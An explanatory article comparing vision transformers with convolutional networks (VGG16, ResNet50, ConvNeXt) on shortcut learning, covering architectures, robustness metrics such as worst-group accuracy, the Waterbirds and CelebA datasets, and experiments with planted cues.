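# Are large vision transformers more robust to shortcut learning than convolutional networks such as VGG16 and ResNet50?

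## What is shortcut learning, and how do the compared networks read an image?

Shortcut learning happens when a model learns a rule that gives the right answer only under the conditions of its training. An image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, may label birds by the water behind them, or pneumonia by a metal token that appears on one hospital's X-rays. Such a classifier does well in ordinary tests, but its errors appear when the background or the hospital changes.

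Two families of neural network dominate image classification. Convolutional networks slide small filters over the image. They were the leading design through the 2010s, and VGG16 and ResNet50 are two of the best known. Vision transformers, which researchers at Google introduced in October 2020, cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Researchers disagree about whether vision transformers are less prone to shortcuts, and their experiments have produced conflicting results.

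### A cow and its grass

Cows in photographs usually stand on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows well in such pictures but fail on a cow at the beach. The animal's shape is a *core feature*, a property of the image that defines its label. Grass has a *spurious correlation* with the label "cow", a statistical link in the data between a label and a cue that does not define it. A network that outputs "cow" whenever grass is present follows a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on the training data and similar test data but fails when conditions change.

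The correlation is a fact about the photographs and the shortcut is a fact about one trained network. Two networks can therefore train on the same photographs and differ in how far they rely on the grass. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, write the situation as

x = ρ(z_inv, z_e)

where x is the image, z_inv stands for the core features (they call them invariant), z_e for the features of the environment, such as grass or sand, and ρ for the process that turns both into pixels. The network receives only x. Nothing in the pixels marks which of them came from the cow and which from the meadow.

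Ordinary testing misses this kind of error. Practitioners usually split one collection of photographs at random into a training set and a test set. A network that has memorised accidental details of its training photographs (overfitting) does badly on the test set, but one that identifies cows by the grass still does well, because the test cows stand on grass too. Geirhos and colleagues describe decision rules as nested sets. Of all possible rules, some fit the training data, fewer also fit a similar test set, and fewer still keep working when the conditions change.

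### Why training permits shortcuts

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a quantity called the loss. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here N is the number of training images, xᵢ is one image, yᵢ is its correct label, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to that label. The loss depends only on these probabilities, not on how the network arrives at them, so using any cue that predicts the label can lower the loss, even if the designers did not intend the network to use it.

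In a hypothetical training set, half the images show cows and half show camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A network that uses only the ground, and gives 95% probability to the animal usually found on it, has a loss of about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a network that gives each animal 50%. Using the ground alone therefore removes most of the loss, and only 5% of the images contradict the rule. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, no training image would distinguish a rule based on the ground from one based on the animal, and the loss could approach zero under either.

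Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once a simple predictor is available, since images it already classifies correctly and confidently contribute very little to the next adjustment of its weights. A larger dataset does not necessarily help, because a million photographs of cows will mostly show grass, just as a thousand do.

Which rule a network learns first depends on its *inductive bias*, the set of assumptions that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation procedure. Architecture can matter a good deal for some cues. In their toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of a picture and moons in the other two corners. A network that gives every pixel its own weight can separate stars from moons by location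 alone. They note that convolution blocks this shortcut by design because it applies the same filter everywhere.

### VGG16

The networks compared here usually receive the same input, a 224 × 224 pixel colour image with three numbers per pixel. VGG16, the oldest, is built from repeated filters of 3 × 3 pixels. Simonyan and Zisserman introduced it at Oxford in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014).

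Each of the 64 filters in VGG16's first layer holds 27 weights, nine for each colour. At every position, the filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by these weights and adds up the products, plus a constant. The network then sets negative results to zero. This gives one map per filter, showing where a small pattern occurs, such as an edge in a certain direction. The next layer applies its own 3 × 3 filters to these 64 maps, and so on through thirteen convolutional layers in five groups. After each group, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 square, which halves the width of the maps from 224 to 112, then to 56, 28, 14 and 7. The number of maps grows from 64 to 512 over the course of the network.

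Stacking layers widens a value's *receptive field*, the region of the image it can depend on. Two 3 × 3 layers in a row cover 5 × 5 pixels, and three cover 7 × 7. Simonyan and Zisserman preferred the stack to a single large filter partly because it uses fewer weights. With C maps going in and out of each layer, three 3 × 3 layers need 27C² weights, while one 7 × 7 layer needs 49C². With the pooling steps in between, the receptive field reaches 196 pixels at the thirteenth layer, slightly less than the width of the image.

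The last maps hold 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers. VGG16 passes them to three dense layers, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before. The first two layers have 4,096 units each, and the third has 1,000, one per class. A softmax function then turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one. The first dense layer has about 103 million of the network's 138 million parameters. It has separate weights for each of the 49 positions in the maps, so VGG16 is more sensitive to location than the star-and-moon example might suggest.

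### ResNet50

By 2015 researchers had found that adding layers to such a stack eventually made it worse, even on its own training data. This was odd, because a deeper network could in principle copy a shallower one and let the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, made that easy by adding the input of a small group of layers to its output:

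y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input to the group of layers and F(x) is what those layers compute. If the group works best by leaving x unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. According to Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025) in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, the added path also carries the correction signal of training back undiminished, so early layers in a very deep network still receive a usable signal. He and colleagues named these paths "shortcut connections", but the name is unrelated to shortcut learning. The other common term, *residual connection*, avoids the confusion.

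ResNet50 starts with 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, applied at every second position, which gives maps 112 positions wide. Pooling reduces the width to 56. Sixteen residual blocks follow, in stages of three, four, six and three, and the maps shrink to 28, 14 and then 7. Each block has three layers: a 1 × 1 convolution that reduces the number of maps, a 3 × 3 convolution that combines neighbouring positions, and another 1 × 1 convolution that restores the number of maps. The network then averages each of its 2,048 final maps over all 49 positions and feeds the averages to a single dense layer. The averaging discards most of the information about where a pattern occurred. It also removes the need for VGG16's large dense layers, so ResNet50 has only 25.6 million parameters despite its greater depth.

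### The vision transformer

The transformer comes from language processing, where it operates on a sequence of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) turned the image into such a sequence and changed little else. They could not treat each pixel as a word because attention compares every element with every other, and 50,176 pixels would make about 2.5 billion pairs.

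Vision transformers cut the image into square patches. For example, a 224 × 224 image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the network multiplies by a learned matrix to get the patch's *embedding*, a vector of fixed length. This vector has 768 entries in ViT-B, the base size, and 1,024 in ViT-L, the large size.

The network then puts one more vector, the *class token*, in front of the 196 patches. It corresponds to no part of the image and collects information for the final decision. The network adds a learned *position embedding* to each of the 197 vectors. Attention by itself ignores the order of its input, so without these embeddings, shuffling the patches would not change the result. At the start of training, the position embeddings contain no information about the image's layout, and the network has to learn from data which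 patches are next to each other.

The sequence passes through 12 identical blocks in ViT-B and 24 in ViT-L. Each block has a self-attention layer, which moves information between patches, and a small dense network, which processes each vector separately. Residual connections run around both. The attention formula, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that proposed the transformer for machine translation, is

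Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

- Q, K and V are matrices with one row for each of the 197 vectors. The network computes them by multiplying the vectors by three learned matrices. A row of Q is a *query*, a row of K a *key* and a row of V a *value*.
- QKᵀ, the product of Q with the transpose of K, contains the dot product of every query with every key. This is a table of 197 × 197 scores, and a high score means that a query and a key match well.
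- d_k is the length of a key, 64 in both ViT-B and ViT-L. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors.
- The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one.
- Multiplying by V replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the values.

If the class token's row puts a weight of 0.3 on a patch that shows a horn, 30% of what the token receives comes from that patch. Each layer runs several such operations, called *heads*, in parallel. ViT-B has twelve per layer and ViT-L has sixteen. Each head has its own learned matrices, and the layer joins their results. After the last block, only the class token goes to the classifier.

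### A neighbourhood or the whole image

A convolutional layer combines values from a small neighbourhood, while an attention layer can combine values from the entire image, even in the first block. In VGG16, no unit before the dense layers depends on two opposite corners of the image at once. In ResNet50, the receptive field becomes larger than the image during the stage whose feature maps are 14 positions wide, after many local steps. A convolutional filter also keeps the same weights for every image after training, whereas attention weights depend on the image, so they differ between a cow on grass and a cow on sand.

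ConvNeXt blurs this contrast because it is a convolutional network designed to resemble a transformer. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built it by altering a ResNet50 step by step, without adding attention. They adopted the transformers' training recipe, made the network first cut the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, and changed the internal proportions of the blocks. They also enlarged the filters from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 and applied each filter to only one feature map. In the first stage, such a filter spans seven patches, or 28 pixels. ConvNeXt therefore shares nearly all of a vision transformer's modern features, but each filter still covers only a local area. Comparing a transformer with ConvNeXt isolates the effect of attention better than comparing it with VGG16, which also differs from a transformer in age, training and layout.

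| Network | Published | Parameters | What a spatial layer combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | September 2014 | 138 million | 3 × 3 neighbourhood |
| ResNet50 | December 2015 | 25.6 million | 3 × 3 neighbourhood (7 × 7 in the first layer) |
| ViT-B | October 2020 | 86 million | all patches |
| ViT-L | October 2020 | about 304 million | all patches |
| ConvNeXt | January 2022 | 29 to 350 million, by version | 7 × 7 neighbourhood |

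Dosovitskiy and colleagues report 307 million parameters for ViT-L, while Liu and colleagues report 304 million. Later work added two smaller transformers, ViT-S with about 22 million parameters and ViT-Ti with about 6 million. ResNet50 is close in size to ViT-S and less than a tenth the size of ViT-L.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Most people first train these networks on a large general collection of labelled photographs (*pre-training*), then continue training on the smaller dataset of their own task (*fine-tuning*). To fine-tune a vision transformer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace the part that produced the old class scores with a new layer whose weights start at zero. This layer has one output per new class, so two for cows and camels. Training then continues, usually with smaller adjustments, and the rest of the network keeps much of what it learned in pre-training. Convolutional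 networks go through the same procedure.

The comparisons repeatedly use two image collections. ImageNet-1k has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k, which Liu and colleagues call ImageNet-22K, has about 14 million images in 21,841 classes, including those 1,000.

Some model names indicate the pre-training dataset. DeiT is a vision transformer pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k, with heavy data augmentation such as random crops, colour changes and blends of two pictures. Big Transfer, or BiT, is a family of modified ResNets. BiT-S is pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and BiT-M on ImageNet-21k. A network pre-trained on images of cows in many surroundings may already have a usable representation of the animal. Its parameters then need to change less to use the cow's shape than those of a network that could rely only on the grass. Comparing a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k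 with a ResNet50 pre-trained on ImageNet-1k therefore mixes the effects of architecture and pre-training data.

### Two opposite predictions

The way attention works suggests that transformers should be less prone to shortcut learning. A network can recognise grass from a single patch, but it has to combine many patches to recognise a cow's outline. Bourceanu and colleagues argue that attention helps a network capture broad spatial relationships as well as local detail, because it relates all patches to one another from the first layer onward. On this view, a transformer can link the cow's head, legs and back early on, and the class token can give the surrounding meadow almost no weight.

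The same freedom could also make a vision transformer more prone to shortcut learning. Convolution has built-in constraints that treat nearby pixels as related and a pattern as meaning the same thing wherever it occurs. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from examples. Ghosal and colleagues reasoned that a network with fewer constraints may overfit more readily, and that connections between all patches could make a spurious correlation easier to pick up. The attention weights can single out the grass just as well as the cow, and the loss does not distinguish between them as long as both predict the label.

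Both arguments have a gap. The optimistic one shows that a transformer can relate the parts of an animal, but training may not lead it to do so when the grass is enough to classify the image. The pessimistic one assumes that the constraints of convolution prevent a network from relying on the grass. Those constraints do hinder a rule based on location, but grass is a local pattern that looks similar wherever it appears in the image, the kind a small sliding filter detects best.

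## How is reliance on a shortcut measured, and when is a comparison fair?

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't show which of these two predictions is right, because the cows in the test images usually stand on grass too. Experimenters therefore change the test images so that the cue no longer goes with the label, or separately score the images where it already doesn't. They use several measures to do this, and which of two networks ranks higher can depend on the measure.

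### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Take two invented networks, A and B, and a test set in which 95% of the images follow the correlation (cows on grass, camels on sand) and 5% contradict it. Network A classifies 98% of the ordinary images correctly and 60% of the others. Network B manages 94% and 80%. Their average accuracies are

A: 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

B: 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 80% = 93.3%

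A has the higher average accuracy, although it misclassifies 40% of the images that contradict the correlation, twice B's error rate on them. Which model ranks first depends on how common these images are in the test set. If they made up more than one sixth of it, B would have the higher average.

*Worst-group accuracy* does not depend on the mix. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort the images into groups, one for each combination of label and cue, so two animals and two kinds of ground give four groups. For a group g with n_g test images, and a network that outputs the class f(x) for image x,

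Acc_g = (1/n_g) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], summed over the images in g

worst-group accuracy = the smallest Acc_g

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If cows on sand and camels on grass are equally hard, B now scores higher, 80% to 60%.

Computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing the cue and recording it for every test image, so a shortcut that nobody suspects goes unnoticed. The result also depends on a single group, often the one with the fewest images. If that group has 200 images and the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences researchers would like to interpret. A low value can also occur without a shortcut. A network that gets 70% in every group has the same worst-group accuracy as one that gets 99% when the cue points to the correct class and 70% when it points to the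 wrong one.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of the fine-tuning experiments use two datasets. The first is *Waterbirds*, which Sagawa and colleagues built by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

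These figures imply roughly 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, with about 180 of the landbirds on water. A waterbird on land is therefore harder to classify both because its background is unusual for its class and because its class is rarer. A network that outputs "landbird" whenever the picture is unclear will do badly on this group even if it relies little on the background. Its accuracy on waterbirds over water gives some idea of how much of this error comes from class frequency.

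In the validation and test sets, by contrast, half the birds of each type are on water and half on land, so that the rare groups have enough images for a stable estimate. Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy that weights the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the *training* set. Without the weighting, networks A and B would average 79% and 87% on a balanced test set, and B would score higher on both measures.

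A balanced validation set also makes tuning easier than it would be in practice, as Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) left the correlation in their validation data, as it would be in a hospital with few images. They found that having too few minority images made both tuning and the choice of a final model unreliable.

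*CelebA* contains celebrity photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues use, the network has to separate blond from dark hair, and gender is the cue. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. This is a slightly smaller share than the smallest group in Waterbirds, but about 25 times as many images. Researchers can't create more images of blond men by pasting, as they can with the composite images in Waterbirds, so the test set keeps its natural imbalance.

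Some studies use CelebA with a different version of this task. Ghosal and colleagues train models to identify gray hair instead of blond. Of the 4,010 gray-haired people in their training data, 3,208 (about 80%) are men, so the cue for the target hair colour is being male, whereas in the blond version it is being female. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) uses blond hair, but first removes images until gender no longer predicts hair colour, then swaps images to create a correlation of a chosen strength. Worst-group accuracies from different versions are not comparable.

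### Taking the cue away

With a planted shortcut, the simplest test is to remove it. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, put a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels into every training image, at a position that depends on the class. They then test each network on images with the patch and on a clean test set without it:

accuracy difference = |Acc_shortcut − Acc_clean|

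They compute a loss difference in the same way from the cross-entropy. A large value is supposed to indicate heavy reliance on the patch.

This difference can mislead. The patch makes the task so easy that accuracy with it was nearly perfect in their experiments, so the difference is roughly 100% minus the clean accuracy, which is also low for a network that is bad at recognising the objects. Suppose network P scores 100% with the patch and 60% without, while network Q scores 100% and 70%. P appears more dependent on the shortcut, by 40 points to 30. But after training on images that never had a patch, P might reach only 65% on the clean test set and Q might reach 90%. Training with the patch would then have lowered clean accuracy by 5 points for P and 20 for Q.

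Suhail and Sethi describe no such control. Tsoy and Konstantinov build it into their measure, which is

er(θˢ) − er(θᶜ)

where θˢ stands for the weights after training on skewed data, θᶜ for the weights after otherwise identical training on clean data, and er for the error rate on one and the same clean test set. The price is a second training run for every network. They also repeat each experiment five times, since chance differences between runs could otherwise pass for an effect of the shortcut.

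"Clean" has two meanings in this literature. Suhail and Sethi's clean images have no patch. Tsoy and Konstantinov plant a small handwritten digit in the corner of photographs, and their clean images contain a random digit. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of training methods that use explanations, also assigns its cue at random for testing. In a ten-class task, a random cue matches the true class in one image out of ten, so a network that follows the cue will score about 10%. If the cue is missing, the same network may use the object instead and do much better. It may also do badly because it never saw an image without a patch during training.

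### Making the cue contradict the object

A sharper test uses only images in which the cue points to a wrong class. Let y be the class of the object and t the class that the cue indicates, with t ≠ y. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, define

conflict accuracy = P[f(x) = y]

cue-choice rate = P[f(x) = t]

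The texture-choice rate is the share of conflict images, in which the texture and the digit indicate different classes, that a classifier assigns to the texture's class. With only two classes, this rate and accuracy add up to one, so either is enough. When there are more, reporting both separates errors caused by the texture from other errors. In a test with ten digits, classifiers trained on images whose textures carried no information about the digit were right on 58.9% of the conflict images and chose the texture's class on 5.1%. The remaining 36% were other errors, which a reader who saw only the accuracy might have blamed on the texture. After training with a texture that always matched the digit, accuracy was 0.5% and the texture-choice rate was 97.5%.

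Conflict images make a network choose between cues that rarely disagree in ordinary pictures. A network can use both shape and texture but follow texture when they disagree, and its conflict accuracy will look the same as if it had never learned the shape. Park and colleagues therefore add images with the texture removed and others with most of the object blurred away. The cue-conflict images that give one object's shape another object's texture also can't show whether a network that follows texture has learned the shape.

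### Swapping only the background

Ghosal and colleagues measure consistency. They paste the same bird onto a water background and a land background, which gives a pair of images x and x̄, and check whether the network's output stays the same. They count only pairs whose first image the network classifies correctly. Written as a share,

consistency = (pairs with f(x) = f(x̄) = y) / (pairs with f(x) = y)

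This measure comes close to the definition of a shortcut, because only the background changes within a pair. It can still mislead, since a network that outputs "landbird" for every picture has a consistency of 100% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Because of the condition, each network is also tested on its own set of pairs, so a weak network that is right only about the easiest birds may look steadier than it is. The test has 11,788 pairs, which is also the number of photographs in the entire bird collection, so the networks had probably seen some of the birds during training. ImageNet-9, a test set for networks trained on ImageNet, applies the same idea by comparing average accuracy when the background comes from the object's own class with average accuracy when it comes from another class.

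### What has to be equal

A transformer may do better on one of these measures because of its architecture, but also because of other factors, such as its training data. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* compares a ResNet18 trained from scratch with a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet. This suits its purpose of testing a training method on two different networks, but a difference between them could come from pre-training, size or attention. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found a similar mismatch in earlier work that had concluded in favour of transformers. That work had compared transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1k.

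The training recipe is harder to equalise. One earlier study used the same recipe for both families, cutting DeiT's training from 300 passes through the data to 100 and dropping some of its augmentation. According to Pinto and colleagues, this made DeiT perform significantly worse than usual, and they instead kept each network's standard recipe. Using one recipe shows how the architectures compare under that recipe, which may suit one of them better. Keeping the standard recipes shows what a user would get from each finished model, but any difference may come from the recipe rather than the architecture. The most convincing design would tune both networks over the same range of recipes, with the same number of attempts.

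Training settings can affect reliance on a shortcut more than the choice of network does. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned the same ResNet50 on Waterbirds in three ways. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% when they stopped training early, while average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 97.3%. Suhail and Sethi report that a high learning rate, which means larger adjustments at each step, increased reliance on the patch in every architecture they tried.

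Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers with a learning rate of 0.03 and BiT with 0.003. BiT trained for 500 steps, the two smaller transformers for 1,000 and ViT-B for 2,000. At 512 images per step, BiT went through the Waterbirds training set about 53 times and ViT-B about 214 times. Ghosal and colleagues also enlarged the images to 384 × 384 pixels for the transformers and mention no such step for BiT. These settings may well be sensible for each family, but they also found that longer fine-tuning helps a vision transformer with the minority images that determine worst-group accuracy.

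How test images are resized and cropped can also affect a comparison. In an appendix, Pinto and colleagues changed only this step, without retraining the models. The ImageNet accuracy of the largest BiT model rose from 78.16% to 84.49%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNets fail on them, the smallest BiT model rose from 10.97% to 38.98% and overtook ViT-B.

### Equal parameters, unequal capacity

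Researchers often try to match networks by size, usually measured by number of parameters. But *capacity*, the range of rules a network can learn, depends just as much on how the network uses those parameters. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) gives the parameter count as (d + 1)h for a dense layer with d inputs and h units, and (r²C + 1)F for a convolutional layer with F filters of r × r pixels and C input maps. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so a dense layer of 512 units has about 1.57 million parameters. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels has 1,792, but it reuses them at every position and produces far more output values than the dense layer.

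Transformers also reuse their weights, once for each patch, so models with similar parameter counts can need different amounts of computation. Pinto and colleagues compare two versions of ViT-L that cut the image into patches of 32 and 16 pixels and have about 307 and 305 million parameters, respectively. The version with smaller patches has four times as many to process, needs 61 billion operations per image instead of 15 billion, and is more accurate. Among convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-B with 88 million parameters almost always beats the largest BiT, which has 936 million. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) likewise found no correlation between parameter count and its own measure of robustness across a range of image models.

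No better measure is ready to replace parameter count. Pinto and colleagues tried two mathematical measures of complexity. One of them, the path norm, is computed by squaring all the weights, feeding the network an image made of ones and adding up the class scores. It was between 72 and 298 for the BiT models and below 1 for every ViT and ConvNeXt, and it did not order the networks by accuracy. For one transformer, Swin-B, it changed from 0.04 to −315 when only the pre-training data changed. A sensible comparison therefore includes several sizes from each family and reports computation as well as parameters.

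### Absolute and relative losses

Networks that differ in capacity usually differ in clean accuracy as well, and then it matters how one expresses the damage from a shortcut. Let A_c be a network's accuracy on the clean test set after clean training and A_s its accuracy on the same test set after training with the shortcut. The absolute loss is A_c − A_s, and the relative loss is (A_c − A_s)/A_c. Two more invented networks show the problem:

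| | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after clean training | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy after training with the shortcut | 72% | 45% |
| Absolute loss | 18 points | 15 points |
| Relative loss | 20% | 25% |
| Growth of the error rate | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |

D loses fewer points of accuracy, but C keeps a larger share of its original accuracy. D also does better when measured by the growth in errors. Absolute loss is suited to measuring how many more images a network will get wrong. Relative loss is suited to measuring how much of its ability a network lost, though it tends to favour the stronger network.

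Two networks with the same clean accuracy rank the same way on all three measures, so matching their clean accuracy removes the difficulty, though this is not always easy. Stopping the better network's training early would lower its accuracy, but early stopping also left Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet50 with a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Using a smaller version of the better network avoids that problem but introduces a difference in size.

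## What happens when the same shortcut is planted for every network?

Experimenters plant a shortcut by adding an artificial cue to the training images. This allows a more controlled comparison than ordinary photographs do, because every network gets the same cue and the experimenters know which images carry it and how often it predicts the label. The results still conflict. A white patch harmed transformers more than convolutional networks. A digit in the corner of a photograph reduced accuracy less for a small transformer than for VGG-11 and ResNet-18, but more than for ConvNeXt. When a digit sat beside a photograph and both predicted the label perfectly, almost every network ignored the photograph.

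### A white patch whose position gives the class

Suhail and Sethi put their white patch in every training image, in a different place for each class. They used four sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). In a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, the patch covers 16 of 1,024 pixels, or about 1.6%.

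Suhail and Sethi trained a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which consists only of dense layers. On all four datasets, accuracy was nearly perfect with the patch and much lower without it. The gaps in both accuracy and loss were largest for the transformer and smallest for the convolutional network, and they widened with longer training. The paper shows the gaps only in graphs, so it is hard to judge how large the transformer's disadvantage was.

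The researchers also trained a second network to generate images resembling what each classifier had learned from its training data. The images generated from the convolutional network kept recognisable parts of the objects, while those from the transformer were distorted and dominated by traces of the patch. This fits the accuracy results, but the images may differ simply because the method works better on convolutional networks.

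In a 2026 follow-up with Vrinda Goel, Suhail and Sethi added a cue based on the brightness of one region and again found the transformer most susceptible. They suggest that its position embeddings help it locate the patch. That can't be the whole explanation, because an MLP also has direct access to location, through a separate weight for every pixel, yet it relied on the patch less than the transformer did.

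Neither paper gives the sizes of the networks or mentions pre-training. The networks were probably small, since Suhail and Sethi leave deep convolutional networks and larger transformers to future work. Their result is therefore weak evidence about ViT-L, VGG16 or ResNet50. They also don't compare their networks with ones trained on images without the patch.

### A digit in the corner of a photograph

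To compare networks on the same shortcut, Tsoy and Konstantinov blended a handwritten digit of 10 × 10 pixels into the upper-left corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The blending strength is 3/4 in the strong version, which makes the digit bold, and 1/4 in the weak version. The digit is always in the same corner, so a network has to recognise it rather than just locate it.

In the clean training set, every image has a random digit. In the skewed set, the digit matches the class in either 127 of every 128 images or 15 of every 16, and the rest keep their random digit. The more common skew, 127 in 128, leaves about 390 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with a random digit. About 350 of those contradict the shortcut, and the others match the class by chance.

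The four networks, VGG-11, ResNet-18, DeiT-Ti and ConvNeXt-T, are smaller relatives of the best-known ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov replaced VGG-11's large dense layers with averaging, so it lacks the separate weights for each position that VGG16 has. All four networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet and went through the photographs 20 times with the same learning rate and the same number of images per step. They are more closely matched than the networks in most comparisons, although ConvNeXt-T has about five times as many parameters as DeiT-Ti.

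The table shows error rates on the clean test set for the bold digit and the more common skew. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Network | Error after clean training | Error after skewed training | Increase in points | Skewed error ÷ clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 7.2% | 52.4% | 45.2 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% | 25.3% | 21.0 | 5.9 |
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4% | 17.5% | 14.1 | 5.1 |
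| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% | 11.6% | 9.7 | 6.1 |

VGG-11 does worst on both measures. ConvNeXt-T has the smallest increase in points, but DeiT-Ti has the smallest ratio. The standard errors of these error rates are at most 0.4 points, so chance doesn't explain the differences between the increases. The ratios for ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T are too close to rank.

The small transformer, DeiT-Ti, did better here than the two older convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. ConvNeXt-T, which has no self-attention, lost even fewer points, so attention is not necessary for a good result. The networks ranked in the same order with the faint digit, with increases of 22.3 points for VGG-11, 7.2 for ResNet-18, 4.6 for DeiT-Ti and 3.6 for ConvNeXt-T.

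### The same networks on birds and faces

Tsoy and Konstantinov also fine-tuned the four networks on their versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. In these versions, the background in Waterbirds and the person's gender in CelebA match the label in 127 of every 128 images, and may match it by chance in the rest.

| Network | Waterbirds error, clean → skewed | Increase | Ratio | CelebA error, clean → skewed | Increase | Ratio |
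|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 2.5% → 25.3% | 22.8 | 10.1 | 6.0% → 21.3% | 15.3 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% → 18.2% | 16.1 | 8.7 | 5.9% → 19.4% | 13.5 | 3.3 |
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0% → 19.9% | 17.9 | 10.0 | 5.8% → 20.4% | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% → 10.9% | 10.1 | 13.6 | 5.8% → 20.8% | 15.0 | 3.6 |

On Waterbirds, DeiT-Ti's error increases by 1.8 points more than ResNet-18's, a difference of a little under three standard errors. Their clean error rates are almost equal, so this comparison does not depend much on the choice of measure. ConvNeXt-T has the smallest increase but the largest ratio, because its clean error is only 0.8% and dividing by such a small number makes any increase look large. Judged by the number of mistakes, ConvNeXt-T is the best of the four here, with little more than half as many as ResNet-18.

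Architecture made the least difference on CelebA, the dataset on which the networks were best matched in clean accuracy. All four networks start at about the same error rate and end within two points of one another. The standard errors after skewed training are between 0.4 and 0.8 points, so these results hardly support a ranking. VGG-11 has the largest increase in error under the stronger skew but the smallest under the weaker skew of 15 in 16, at 5.0 points against 5.4 to 5.6 for the others. Perhaps all four pre-trained networks can extract gender from a face about equally easily.

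### The same networks without pre-training

Training from scratch changes the picture again. Tsoy and Konstantinov left out ConvNeXt-T because of the computing cost, and they could not get DeiT-Ti to train on Waterbirds. On CIFAR-10 with the more common skew, the other three networks had these error rates:

| Network | Bold digit, clean → skewed | Increase | Faint digit, clean → skewed | Increase |
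|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 7.0% → 57.5% | 50.5 | 6.7% → 46.1% | 39.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.0% → 48.4% | 41.4 | 6.7% → 35.1% | 28.4 |
| DeiT-Ti | 18.7% → 63.3% | 44.6 | 18.4% → 25.2% | 6.8 |

With the bold digit, DeiT-Ti has the highest error after skewed training. But its error was already much higher than the others' after clean training, which Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute to the transformer's greater need for data. VGG-11 has the largest increase in error from clean to skewed training. Suhail and Sethi's measure doesn't subtract error after clean training, so weak object recognition alone could explain why their transformer came last.

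With the faint digit, DeiT-Ti lost only 6.8 points, while ResNet-18 lost 28.4. A likely reason is that the transformer, trained on only 50,000 images, never learned to recognize the faint digit well. If so, it avoided the shortcut through a lack of ability, and its error rate was still high, at 25.2%.

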